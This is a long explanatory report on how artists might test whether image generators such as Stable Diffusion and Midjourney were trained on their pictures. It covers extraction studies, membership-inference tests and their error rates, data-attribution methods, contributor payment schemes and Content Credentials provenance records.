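Someone without access to a developer's files can still test the finished model. An illustrator could try to make it reproduce one of her pictures. Success would be strong evidence that the model was trained on that picture, but this works for very few pictures. She could also run a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given image was in the training data. In principle this works for any picture, but on large models most such tests have done little better than guessing.

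### Near-copies in Stable Diffusion

Most of the early research used Stable Diffusion, because LAION's public list let researchers compare outputs with training pictures. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a picture from each of 9,000 random LAION captions, then looked for the closest match among 12 million training images. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network that compares pictures as lists of numbers, like CLIP, but is built to detect copies; a score near 1 means a close match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, the level above which the researchers saw a significant amount of copying.

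The model often copied only part of an image. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the outputs included the same sofa from a LAION image. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt, so the copies came from other training images.

The 1.88% could be too low, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. It could also be too high for ordinary use, because LAION captions contain phrases closely tied to particular training pictures. About five months later, the same group addressed much of both problems in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023). They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 100,000 randomly chosen prompts written by real users and searched about 400 million training images. Around 1,200 outputs (1.2%) scored above 0.5, although some of these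 were false alarms caused by simple textures. One prompt, "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm", produced a likely copy of an orchid picture credited to someone other than Artgerm, and the designer who typed it would have had no warning.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter definition of a copy and went looking for the pictures most likely to meet it:

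1. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates and used their captions as prompts.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. They looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures among each 500. Every picture starts from different random noise, so results that keep coming out the same suggest memorisation.
4. They compared the suspicious pictures with the real training images.

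For that last comparison they measured the distance between two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two pictures and $d$ is the number of pixel values in each. The result ranges from 0, for identical pictures, to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the researchers counted anything up to 0.15 as a near-copy. They found 94 this way, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. Most showed a recognisable person. Logos and posters made up 14%, and 35% of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice that didn't permit free use.

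### What makes copying more or less likely

Duplication explains much of why some training images can be recovered and others can't. In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that a typical LAION image had 11.6 duplicates, while the training images that generated images matched most closely had 34.1 on average. Nasr and colleagues mostly recovered images with at least 100 duplicates, though they had searched only among heavily duplicated ones. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data, they recovered none.

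Google's Imagen did worse on both duplicated and unusual images. The researchers recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and three of its 500 most unusual ones. They attributed this to Imagen's larger size and to longer training on a smaller dataset. The gap on duplicated images is smaller than it looks, because the top 1,000 images are easier to recover than the top 350,000. But the three unusual images each appeared only once in the data, so posting a distinctive picture only once does not guarantee that it is safe from copying.

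Captions also affect how much a model copies. In their 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied heavily duplicated pictures only when the duplicates also had similar captions. They then fine-tuned models on duplicated pictures with 20 different captions for each, which reduced copying but also moderately reduced quality. A single, very specific caption increases copying because the model learns to link it to one picture. The machine-written captions that developers now favour could therefore increase or reduce copying, depending on how many each picture gets.

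Removing duplicate images from the training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Stability AI removed duplicates before training Stable Diffusion 2.1, which then produced almost no copies of the heavily duplicated pictures that version 1.4 had reproduced. But the 1.2% from real users' prompts came from this same model. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce a training picture largely intact but can be detected only after masking. He found these even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

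A stronger remedy is differentially private training, which limits how much any single picture can change the model's parameters and adds noise to hide the remaining influence. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, lists it among the main defences. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that it made the tests less effective but severely damaged the model's usefulness, so a company that sells attractive pictures has little reason to use it.

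All these counts come from models released in 2022 and 2023, and they can't be assumed to hold for Midjourney V8 or GPT-Image. Better removal of duplicates should have lowered the rate since then, while larger models and repeated training on a small, polished subset would tend to raise it. Current commercial generators are also harder to search, because for most of them an illustrator has neither known captions nor access to the training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the established extraction methods depend on outside help of this kind.

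### Testing a single picture

A membership test doesn't need the model to reproduce anything. Training pushes down the model's error on the training pictures, so that error should be slightly lower for those pictures than for others. The simplest test adds noise to a picture, has the network estimate the noise, and compares the error with a threshold:

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t,j},\,t)\big\|^2,\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } e(x)<\tau$$

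The tester repeats this with $n$ draws of noise, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_n$, and averages the errors. Here $x_{t,j}$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon_j$ added at step $t$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The choice of step matters because the task is easy for any picture with very little noise and hopeless with very heavy noise. Nasr and colleagues got their best results between steps 50 and 300 out of 1,000.

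Two rates describe how well a test works:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\text{used pictures flagged}}{\text{all used pictures tested}},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{\text{unused pictures flagged}}{\text{all unused pictures tested}}$$

Lowering the threshold reduces both the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Researchers usually fix the FPR at 1% and report the TPR, because a false accusation is the more serious mistake. A test that flagged pictures at random would then score 1% on both.

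Early tests reported high detection rates. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* reports a true-positive rate of 100% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Nasr and colleagues reached a true-positive rate of 71% at a false-positive rate of 1% with a stronger method, which trains extra models with and without a given picture and compares their errors. But they worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. Researchers typically train models on it for hundreds of passes, while Stable Diffusion v1.5 went through about 600 million pictures roughly once.

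Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found a second problem: earlier researchers had tested Stable Diffusion with training pictures from LAION but unused pictures from MS-COCO, a research collection of everyday scenes. In that set-up, three error-based tests caught 21 to 31% of the training pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. When Liang and You took both groups from LAION, the figures fell to between 1.3 and 1.6%.

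Researchers also trained an ordinary image classifier to separate LAION pictures from MS-COCO pictures, without ever running Stable Diffusion. It correctly identified 90% of the pictures used in training and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. The original tests had therefore probably been detecting differences between the two photo collections. The case closest to an illustrator's was a model that hobbyists had fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. On that model, the error-based tests scored 0.8 to 1.2%, no better than chance.

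Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) independently reached much the same result in *CDI*. They ran four tests on eight image models and got average true-positive rates of 1.0 to 2.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. The best single result was 5.6%.

*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,397 images. Most of its "infringed" subjects come from known training datasets, and its "non-infringed" pictures come from recent social media uploads. The recent uploads are certain not to have been used in training, but they may also look different from the other images. As in earlier tests, a high score could therefore reflect that visual difference rather than an ability to detect what the model was trained on.

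Tests also often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. If another artist's reading fox was in the training data, a test might wrongly flag the illustrator's own fox. Researchers are working on the problem, and a newer test, *DIME* (2026), includes a measure of how many similar training pictures surround the one in question.

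### What 100 pictures would show

Suppose an illustrator tests 100 pictures, 20 of which the developer used for training. The table shows the average outcome at several published rates, and for a hypothetical test with a true-positive rate of 10%.

| Test | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Used pictures missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, small research model | 71% | 1% | 14.2 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 95% |
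| Imaginary test | 10% | 1% | 2 | 0.8 | 18 | 71% |
| Best average in Dubiński and colleagues | 2.2% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 35% |
| Error-based test on Stable Diffusion v1.5, Liang and You | 1.3% | 1% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 19.7 | 24% |
| Gradient-based test on the same model, Liang and You | 70% | 27% | 14 | 21.6 | 6 | 39% |

The hypothetical test would be mildly useful, with about five correct flags for every two false ones. Real tests on large models are worse. When the error-based test on Stable Diffusion flags a picture, the chance that the developer used it rises from 20% before testing to 24%.

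The gradient-based test trains a classifier on how each picture would change the model's parameters. It looked perfect on the pictures that Liang and You used to set it up, but on new pictures from the same source, it flagged more than a quarter of those the model had not been trained on. The illustrator would get about 36 flags, most of them wrong.

A test can flag a designer's pictures even if the developer used none of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, testing 100 unused pictures has a 63% chance of producing at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

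### Which tests work on closed services

Most membership tests need something that a commercial service doesn't provide. Midjourney returns a finished picture and keeps the network's noise estimates to itself.

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a closed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for near-copies | Prompts, outputs and the original picture | Yes |
| Denoising error against a threshold | Noise estimates at a chosen step | No, unless the developer supplies them |
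| Comparison with specially trained models | The training method, similar data and a large budget | No |
| Gradient-based test | The model's parameters | No |
| Image-to-image test | A feature for uploading and varying a picture | Sometimes |

The image-to-image test is the most promising for outsiders. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) upload a picture with a caption and ask the generator for variations, at settings from almost no change to almost complete freedom. They make ten variations at each setting and keep the one closest to the original. If the variations stay unusually close even when the generator has a lot of freedom, the picture was probably in the training data.

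Bohacek and Farid report true-positive rates of 74 to 90% at 1% false positives, far above the other results on large models, but they tested under much easier conditions. For the 74%, they further trained a finished Stable Diffusion model on just 100 of their own street photographs. A picture among a billion others would presumably be harder to detect. For the 90%, they used 74 images that Stable Diffusion was already known to reproduce almost exactly, so a plain search for near-copies would have caught them as well.

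They also tried ten well-known images on Midjourney v6, all of which it appeared to have memorised, and saw the same pattern. This shows that an outsider can run such a test on a commercial service. But Midjourney's settings work differently, so they couldn't apply their scoring to individual pictures and have no error rates for it, including how often the test would wrongly indicate that Midjourney had trained on an image.

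*Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a test that needs only a service's image-variation feature. Any such test depends on that feature, which the developer can remove or change at any time.

### Testing a whole portfolio

A signal too weak to show that a model was trained on one picture may still be detectable across hundreds. Dubiński and colleagues designed CDI for owners with many works, such as stock agencies and some individual artists. It compares published pictures that the developer may have used with unpublished pictures of the same kind that the developer can't have used.

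1. A neutral third party measures each picture in several ways, including its denoising error at ten noise levels.
2. A simple statistical model learns from part of both groups how to combine these measurements into a score.
3. The third party scores the remaining pictures and checks whether the published ones score higher on average than chance would explain.

That check is a t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar s_P-\bar s_U}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P+v_U/n_U}}$$

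$\bar s_P$ and $\bar s_U$ are the average scores of the published and unpublished groups, $v_P$ and $v_U$ are the variances of the scores, and $n_P$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of pictures. With large groups, $t$ must exceed about 2.33 to be significant at the 1% level. Adding pictures makes the denominator smaller, so even a tiny difference between the averages can become significant with enough pictures.

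If use in training raises a picture's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect is far too small to judge one picture by. With about 1,080 pictures in each group, the average result would just reach the threshold. But if the developer had used only a fifth of the published pictures, as in the 100-picture example, the average difference between the groups would shrink to a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the illustrator would need about 27,000 pictures in each group.

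In their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues needed between 70 and 6,000 published pictures, depending on the model, and as many unpublished ones. On some models the method still worked when more than half of the suspect pictures had not been used in training, as long as there were enough suspect pictures in total. When none had been used, it correctly found no sign of use. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes a similar procedure for autoregressive image models, which build a picture from small units in sequence, so the approach isn't limited to diffusion models.

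The method needed 70 pictures for a model trained on 80,000 images and 6,000 for one trained on about 1.3 million. Larger training sets require more pictures, and several commercial developers report training on more than a billion images. An illustrator with forty pictures on her site has too few to use the method. A stock agency might have enough, but the method also requires the model's noise estimates or parameters, so in practice the developer would have to cooperate, either voluntarily or under a court order.

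### A false-positive rate that nobody can check

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To convince a judge, the illustrator has to show how often the test would flag her fox if the developer had not used it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the generator many times without the fox, but she doesn't have the data or the training method, and couldn't afford the computing if she did.

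Unpublished pictures are the obvious substitute, and CDI relies on them. But an artist usually publishes her best work, so her rejected sketches may differ from the finished posters in ways that a test can detect. Publishing a work also leads other people to produce material about it, which a model can learn from. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopaedia pages and fan writing that use the name. A popular fox poster could likewise inspire fan art and imitations, and a model could learn from those without the original.

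The objection seems right for a closed generator with an unknown dataset. But the tests could still help an auditor decide where to look in the files, since a wrong flag there would waste an hour rather than lead to a lawsuit.

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in advance. An owner picks one mark at random from a large set and publishes it with her work. Later she ranks all the marks by how familiar they are to the model. If the developer didn't use her mark, it has no reason to rank high:

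$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If a designer accepts a rank of $k$ or better for her mark, out of $N$ possible marks, as proof that a model was trained on her work, the chance of a false alarm is at most $k/N$, whatever else is in the training data. For example, if she requires her mark to rank in the top 10 of 1,000, that chance is at most 1%. The test needs no retraining and no comparison pictures.

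The method is hard to apply to images. A code in the page's text would not reach a dataset that keeps only pictures and alt text, and a code in the alt text would be lost if the pictures were recaptioned. A mark inside the picture might survive, but it would have to be too obscure for anyone to copy, and the model might not learn it. Ranking the marks could require the same hidden noise estimates as other tests. The method also can't help with pictures that the illustrator has already published without a mark.

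### Familiar characters, familiar styles and failed searches

Near-copies avoid most of these problems, because two people rarely make the same picture by accident. If a generator given only a short prompt reproduces the fox with the same folds in the lampshade and the same crooked book, some version of the poster was almost certainly in its training data. The prompt must be text only, since a generator that receives the poster as a reference image can copy it without having trained on it. The version it trained on could still have come from the library's events page or the wallpaper site, and a near-copy doesn't settle whether the developer had a licence or is liable.

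A recognisable character is much weaker evidence that a model was trained on a particular image. Nasr and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion can draw an unmistakable Barack Obama that isn't close to any single training photograph. It learned his face from many pictures. A generator that draws a famous cartoon mouse was trained on pictures of the mouse, but they may have been film stills, fan drawings, or photographs of toys or birthday cakes. A little-known character that appears only in one artist's portfolio is far stronger evidence that the model was trained on that artist's work.

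A similar style is even weaker evidence of what a generator was trained on, because many artists share a style. A generator could learn flat colours and thick outlines from hundreds of illustrators, including those who imitate the illustrator making the complaint. Even if the style appears only when the prompt includes her name, that suggests the training captions linked her name to the style, but it doesn't identify any picture used in training.

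Failing to extract an image from a model is almost no evidence that the image wasn't in the training data. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract 350,000 images that were all in Stable Diffusion's training data, and they recovered 94, or about 1 in 3,700. If an illustrator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used her picture, an equally thorough search that finds nothing should lower her estimate only to 49.99%. Her picture probably has fewer duplicates than those images did, so a failed search for it would be even weaker evidence.

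Developers can also block copies without changing what the model learned. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) mention that Midjourney had banned users from generating photographs in Steve McCurry's name because of copyright concerns. Someone who typed his name after the ban would have found no near-copies, whatever was in the training data.

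## Whether an image can be traced to the works behind it

Most images a generator produces aren't near-copies of anything. A designer who types "fox reading under a lamp" gets a new image of a fox. Even a good membership test could only show whether a particular picture was in the training data, not whether it influenced her image.

People use "attribution" to mean three things. Credit means putting a creator's name next to a work. Data attribution means estimating how much each training image influenced a given output. Provenance means recording which tool made a file and what happened to the file afterwards. Doing one doesn't accomplish the others, so a lab could work out that a particular photo influenced a generated image and still not know who took the photo.

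### Influence as the effect of leaving a picture out

The usual definition of influence is a what-if. Take one picture out of the training data, train the model again from scratch, and see whether the new model handles the output worse. "Worse" means a higher loss, the noise-estimation error that training pushes down:

$$I_i(\hat z)=\mathcal L(\hat z,\theta_{-i})-\mathcal L(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the output together with its prompt, $\theta_0$ is the set of parameters of the model trained on everything, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the set for the model trained without picture $i$. If training without a certain photo raises the loss on the fox from 0.100 to 0.103, the photo's influence is 0.003. If the loss doesn't change, the model could have learned to draw this fox without the photo. The formula follows Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), who remove groups of pictures in *Data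 Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*; here the group is a single picture.

Two diffusion models trained separately on the same data produce nearly the same image from the same random noise. A researcher can therefore also check by eye, giving the retrained model the original noise and prompt to see whether the fox has changed.

Testing directly whether a work influenced an image means retraining the model without that work. In 2024 Wang and colleagues worked with MS-COCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs, which is far smaller than a commercial training set. If one training run took a day, leaving out each photo in turn would take 324 years. Leaving out every possible pair would take about 7 billion runs. This is impractical for a generator like Midjourney, so researchers look for faster methods and test them by retraining a small model a limited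 number of times.

### Working backwards from the output

In 2023 Wang and colleagues created test cases with known answers, which attribution research had lacked. They tuned Stable Diffusion for about six minutes on either one picture of an object or a few pictures in one style, then had it generate new pictures of that object or in that style. The pictures used for tuning must have influenced the results, so a good attribution method should rank them above random pictures from LAION. They made more than 18,000 tuned models and over 4 million outputs this way.

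The test was clever but easy, because a picture that a model has just been trained on alone affects it much more than one picture among a billion. The 2023 group also used the test to tune software for comparing images, but the tuning barely helped when they later tried the software on an ordinary model.

Their 2024 method estimates influence on a model that nobody has tuned towards a known answer. It turns the what-if around:

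1. Take the trained model and change its parameters slightly so that its loss on the output goes up. In effect, the model unlearns the fox.
2. While doing so, penalise changes to parameters that matter for other pictures. Without this penalty the method did no better than picking training images at random.
3. Measure the loss on every training image before and after, and rank the images by how much it rose.

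$$\tau_i=\mathcal L(z_i,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal L(z_i,\theta_0)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training image with its caption, and $\theta_{-\hat z}$ denotes the parameters after unlearning. The method needs one round of unlearning per output instead of 118,287 rounds of retraining. It relies on a guess that the training images a model forgets when it unlearns the fox are the ones that contributed to generating it.

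To check the guess for each of 110 outputs, the researchers removed the 500 or 4,000 training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and measured the loss on that output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison with two newer methods and timed all the methods. The table includes these results and gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths.

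| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 4,000 removed | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | None |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 | 12 milliseconds |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 47 seconds |
| Unlearning, 2024 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 hours |
| Unlearning, improved in 2025 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 2.3 hours |
| Fast search, 2025 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 19 milliseconds |

DINO is a general-purpose network for comparing pictures. D-TRAK compares the directions in which the training images and the output shift the model's parameters. It works surprisingly well, but according to the 2024 paper, nobody quite knows why.

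Removing random images does 3.5 thousandths of damage whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, so that figure is presumably the effect of retraining itself. Removing the 500 images picked by the 2024 unlearning method did about 2.1 thousandths more damage than that, a real improvement over the 1.3 for images picked by plain visual similarity. But unlearning's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and D-TRAK did better on a different measure, how far the pixel values shifted when the retrained model generated the picture again.

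Time is the bigger problem. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds in this set-up, and tracing it by unlearning took 2.3 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, tracing one picture costs about $4.60, while a commercial service sells a picture for 5 to 10 cents.

The fast search avoids most of that computation. In 2025 Wang and colleagues used the slow method to rank training images for about 5,000 outputs, then trained a small network to predict the rankings. After that, tracing a new output takes only an ordinary image search. The search ranks the training images but doesn't measure how much each one influenced the output. The illustrator's fox could rank third with a large influence or almost none, which makes the ranking hard to use for dividing money.

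The researchers also ran the search on Stable Diffusion with LAION-400M, which is much closer to a commercial generator. Retraining was not feasible there, so they could only check that the fast search agreed with the slow method on 100,000 preselected candidates per output. The two methods could both still be wrong. On this model, the slow method's rankings also depended heavily on how similar the captions were, which is somewhat worrying for anyone who hoped to trace a drawing style.

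### The methods of 2026

Two newer methods improve on these results, at least on small collections. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) presents a form of unlearning called MUCS, which ran 1.5 to 2.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the test, since earlier unlearning methods did worse than D-TRAK in this comparison, whereas Wang's group had found that they did about equally well.

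*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) introduces TID, a method that estimates how much removing a training image would change the model's noise estimates around the generated image. Earlier methods mostly looked at changes in the loss. A second version, TIDE, is trained to reproduce TID's rankings from signals the generator already computes while generating an image, so it can trace the image in less time than the generator takes to make it.

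Each method was tested by removing the 2% of training images it ranked highest for each output, retraining the model and regenerating the output from the same noise. The resulting changes were then compared with those after removing random images. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random, and 1 means perfect separation. On ArtBench-10, a collection of paintings, TID scored 0.889, TIDE and MUCS both scored 0.850, and DINO, which compares only visual similarity, scored 0.567. The scores were closer on MS-COCO, with TID at 0.783, TIDE at 0.748, MUCS at 0.738 and DINO at 0.731.

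MS-COCO is the only one of the paper's datasets with text prompts, so it is closest to what a designer uses. On it, the quick version is barely better than searching for similar pictures. I doubt anyone would notice this from the paper's headline claim about speed, but it matters more than speed for a payment scheme.

### Comparing descriptions instead of parameters

A score doesn't show an illustrator what her picture and the output have in common. In *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe each picture in short statements from a fixed vocabulary, such as "has pattern: striped". The statements form a knowledge graph, a network in which pictures with the same attribute connect to the same point. The method ranks training images by how many attributes they share with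 the output, and anyone can see which attributes they share.

The researchers tested this on a small generator trained on 44,000 captioned fashion photos. In ten experiments, they removed the top matches, retrained the generator and generated the pictures again. The average similarity score fell from about 0.53 to 0.50, and an existing method based on image and text similarity produced almost the same drop. The graph is easier to read but, by this measure, no more accurate. The researchers don't report a run with random pictures removed, so part of the drop may come from retraining alone.

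In their second experiment, the researchers studied pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. They had no access to the training data of a large commercial model, so they used frames from ten Ghibli films instead. Of 1,519 attributes that the generator had added to ordinary photos, all but 40 also appeared in the frames.

This result shows only that the pictures look like Ghibli films, and a generator could have learned that look from fan art. The matches were also spread almost evenly over the ten films, at 9 to 11% each, as one would expect if the attributes were too general to identify a source.

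Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026) get better results in a follow-up, *FrED*, which combines visual similarity with a graph of facts about artists, including their movements, teachers and influences. They compared the method's predictions with the behaviour of 64 models, each trained on a random half of the data. On generated pictures in the smaller of two ArtBench tests, the predictions had a rank correlation of 21% with the models' actual behaviour, against 9% for the best simple similarity measure and 32% for the best method with access to the model. Even the best method fell far short of the 100% that perfect predictions would reach.

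### Why every method needs the training set

FrED needs no access to the generator's parameters, but it needs the training images. So does *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which compares small patches of an output with patches of the training images. Unlearning has to measure the loss on each training image, and the fast searches need a stored list of numbers for each one. All of these methods rank candidate images that someone has to supply.

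An outsider could search LAION-5B for the pictures most similar to a Midjourney image, but the search would always return a top match, even if the true source were missing from the dataset. If the source came from a private deal, for example, the top match would only be a lookalike. Aivalis and colleagues suggest collecting similar pictures from the web when the real training set is unavailable. That may produce useful leads, but it has the same flaw.

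The developer could run the search, since it has the data. Researchers at Adobe co-wrote the unlearning papers and researchers at Sony co-wrote the one on TIDE, so at least two companies with large creative catalogues employ people who know how to do it. When a company keeps its dataset secret, that secrecy prevents credit even where the tracing method works.

Crediting a work's creator also requires a name, which a training file may not include. Licensed collections can keep better records. Getty Images says that Bria's cataloguing system records each asset with a clear link to its origin, and also that Bria removes naming and identifying metadata from the training datasets. Both statements can be true if the catalogue is separate from the training files. The model is then trained without the photographer's name, and Bria can still look up where a picture came from, although a designer using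 the generator can't.

### Whether credit makes sense for a billionth of a picture

Suppose the developer opened everything. There might still be nobody in particular to credit.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found a way to remove a training image's influence exactly, without retraining. They trained about 22 small models, each on a different half of the data, and averaged their noise estimates to generate a picture. A different combination of models had seen each training image. Switching off those models and generating the picture again shows what would have happened without that image.

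They did this for every source in a collection and recorded the largest change that removing any one of them could cause. That change shrank steadily as the training sets grew. In one experiment with black-and-white handwritten digits, each source was a random batch of about 300 digits, and 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed the same pixel for pixel whichever source they removed. They call such outputs unattributable. Extending the trend to 100 million images, they expect the largest change from any single source to be imperceptible.

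That is a long extension, since their biggest training set had 162,770 images. But they also found that, even with much smaller training sets, removing a digit that looked almost identical to the output often made no visible difference. An illustrator should therefore be cautious when a generated fox resembles hers, because her fox may not be the cause.

One reply is that leaving out a single picture is the wrong test of influence. If the fox poster is on three websites, removing one copy changes nothing because the model still learns from the other two, so by this measure none of the three had any influence. *GUDA* (2026) therefore considers how a model would change without a whole group of pictures, such as everything in one artistic style. In the MS-COCO tests, removing 500 images chosen for their relevance, 0.4% of the data, was enough to change many outputs. The drawback is that tracing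 an image to a group does not identify an individual artist to credit.

Influence is also uneven. A prompt with an artist's name in it, or a generator that a studio has tuned on twelve drawings by one illustrator, can produce pictures with an obvious main source. In the test with known answers, unlearning was especially good at finding the right pictures when the model had been tuned on an artist's style. Credit makes sense in such cases, and a designer who typed the name or uploaded the drawings already knows whom to credit.

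Naming one illustrator as the source of an ordinary image made from an ordinary prompt looks hard to defend on present evidence. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment. A company can still pay people for supplying pictures without knowing how each picture influenced the generator's outputs.

### How contributors get paid

The stock libraries mostly pay contributors for the pictures they supply. Adobe says it pays Adobe Stock contributors for the use of their pictures in training Firefly, but its page on the subject gives no rate. Its first Firefly bonus, in 2023, depended on how many accepted pictures a contributor had and how often customers had licensed them over the previous year. A rule like that rewards pictures that sell well on the stock site, regardless of how much they influenced the generator.

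Shutterstock licensed millions of images to OpenAI for training. According to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), Shutterstock pays 20% of the licensing revenue to the contributors whose work was included and lets contributors opt out of training. Because the payment comes from the sale of the dataset, a contributor earns nothing extra if the generator becomes popular.

Bria has advertised a different rule, which bases payments on the estimated influence of licensed pictures on what customers generate. Whether this is fairer depends on how accurate the estimates are. The Getty summary covers Bria's sourcing and cataloguing but not payment, so a photographer can't use it to check what she is owed.

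Some arithmetic shows how little there may be to share. Imagine a pool of $10 million, which at Shutterstock's 20% would take $50 million in licensing revenue, and split it equally over the 479 million images that Getty declares:

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{479{,}000{,}000}\approx \$0.021$$

That's about 2 cents per picture. An illustrator with 40 pictures would get 84 cents, and a photographer with 5,000 would get $104. No company has announced such a pool, so this example only shows the rough scale of the payments.

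Paying contributors by influence changes how the money is divided but doesn't increase the total. Suppose a generated picture sells for 5 cents, 20% goes to contributors, and the 1,000 most influential training images share it equally. Each earns a thousandth of a cent, so a training image has to rank among the top 1,000 for 100,000 such pictures to earn a dollar. A few training images that influence the results of many users' prompts could earn a good deal, but most would earn nothing.

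Developers could also manipulate the measure of influence. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found with a small text model that paying authors by measured influence can reward a company for paying them less. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a paper on music, proposes that the form of each creator's contract depend on how accurately the platform can trace outputs to their catalogue. For image generators, where tracing at full scale is still unproven, that idea seems to favour flat payments for now. An equal split is crude, but contributors can easily check it themselves.

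### What Content Credentials record

Content Credentials are provenance records in the C2PA format, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software attaches the record when it creates or edits a file, adds a fingerprint of the file's contents and digitally signs both. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

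The record below is an invented example in plain words. A real one is machine-readable code.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| File | fox-poster.png, with its fingerprint |
| Created | 1 December 2026, by an image generator; marked as AI-made |
| Ingredient | lamp-sketch.jpg, uploaded by the designer as a reference |
| Edited | 2 December 2026, in a photo editor: cropped, colours adjusted, title added |
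| Signatures | The generator's developer and the maker of the photo editor |

The "ingredient" entry lists a file that the designer supplied for this particular job, so it shows her lamp sketch but not the training images. The software logs what it handles while making the poster. At that point the generator has a prompt, the sketch and its parameters, none of which lists the training images.

Content Credentials also let an illustrator attach her name to her own drawing of a fox before she publishes it. Adobe, a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, lists showing who created a work among the group's aims. The illustrator's name stays with the file as long as websites keep the record, but the name doesn't carry over into a model trained on the drawing, because training converts the file into pixel values and leaves out the record.

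The format could in principle hold more information. *Content ARCs* (2025) points out that a provenance record attached to the model itself could describe its training datasets, and a poster's record could then refer to the model's. But the developer would have to supply that description, and most developers now withhold this information.

Even the information the records do hold is easily lost. OpenAI adds C2PA records and SynthID, an invisible watermark, to its images and offers a public tool that checks for them. But it warns that people can remove these signals and that some don't survive edits or a move between platforms. If a client checks a poster with the tool and finds nothing, the poster may still have come from a generator.

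## What designers say, do and trust

Designers can't run most of these tests or tracing methods themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust a generator and the company behind it. Surveys differ widely on how much creative professionals use AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) found that 88% of 378 professional visual artists never use image generators. A few months later, Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) reported that the average creative spends 19 hours a week prompting and generating material with AI. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in who took the surveys.

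### Support for disclosure, consent and pay

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) provides an early baseline from a survey of 459 artists between March and September 2023. The researchers recruited about half through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont and emails to artists, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Anyone who identified as an artist or worked in an arts-related field could take part, and only 44% called themselves professional artists.

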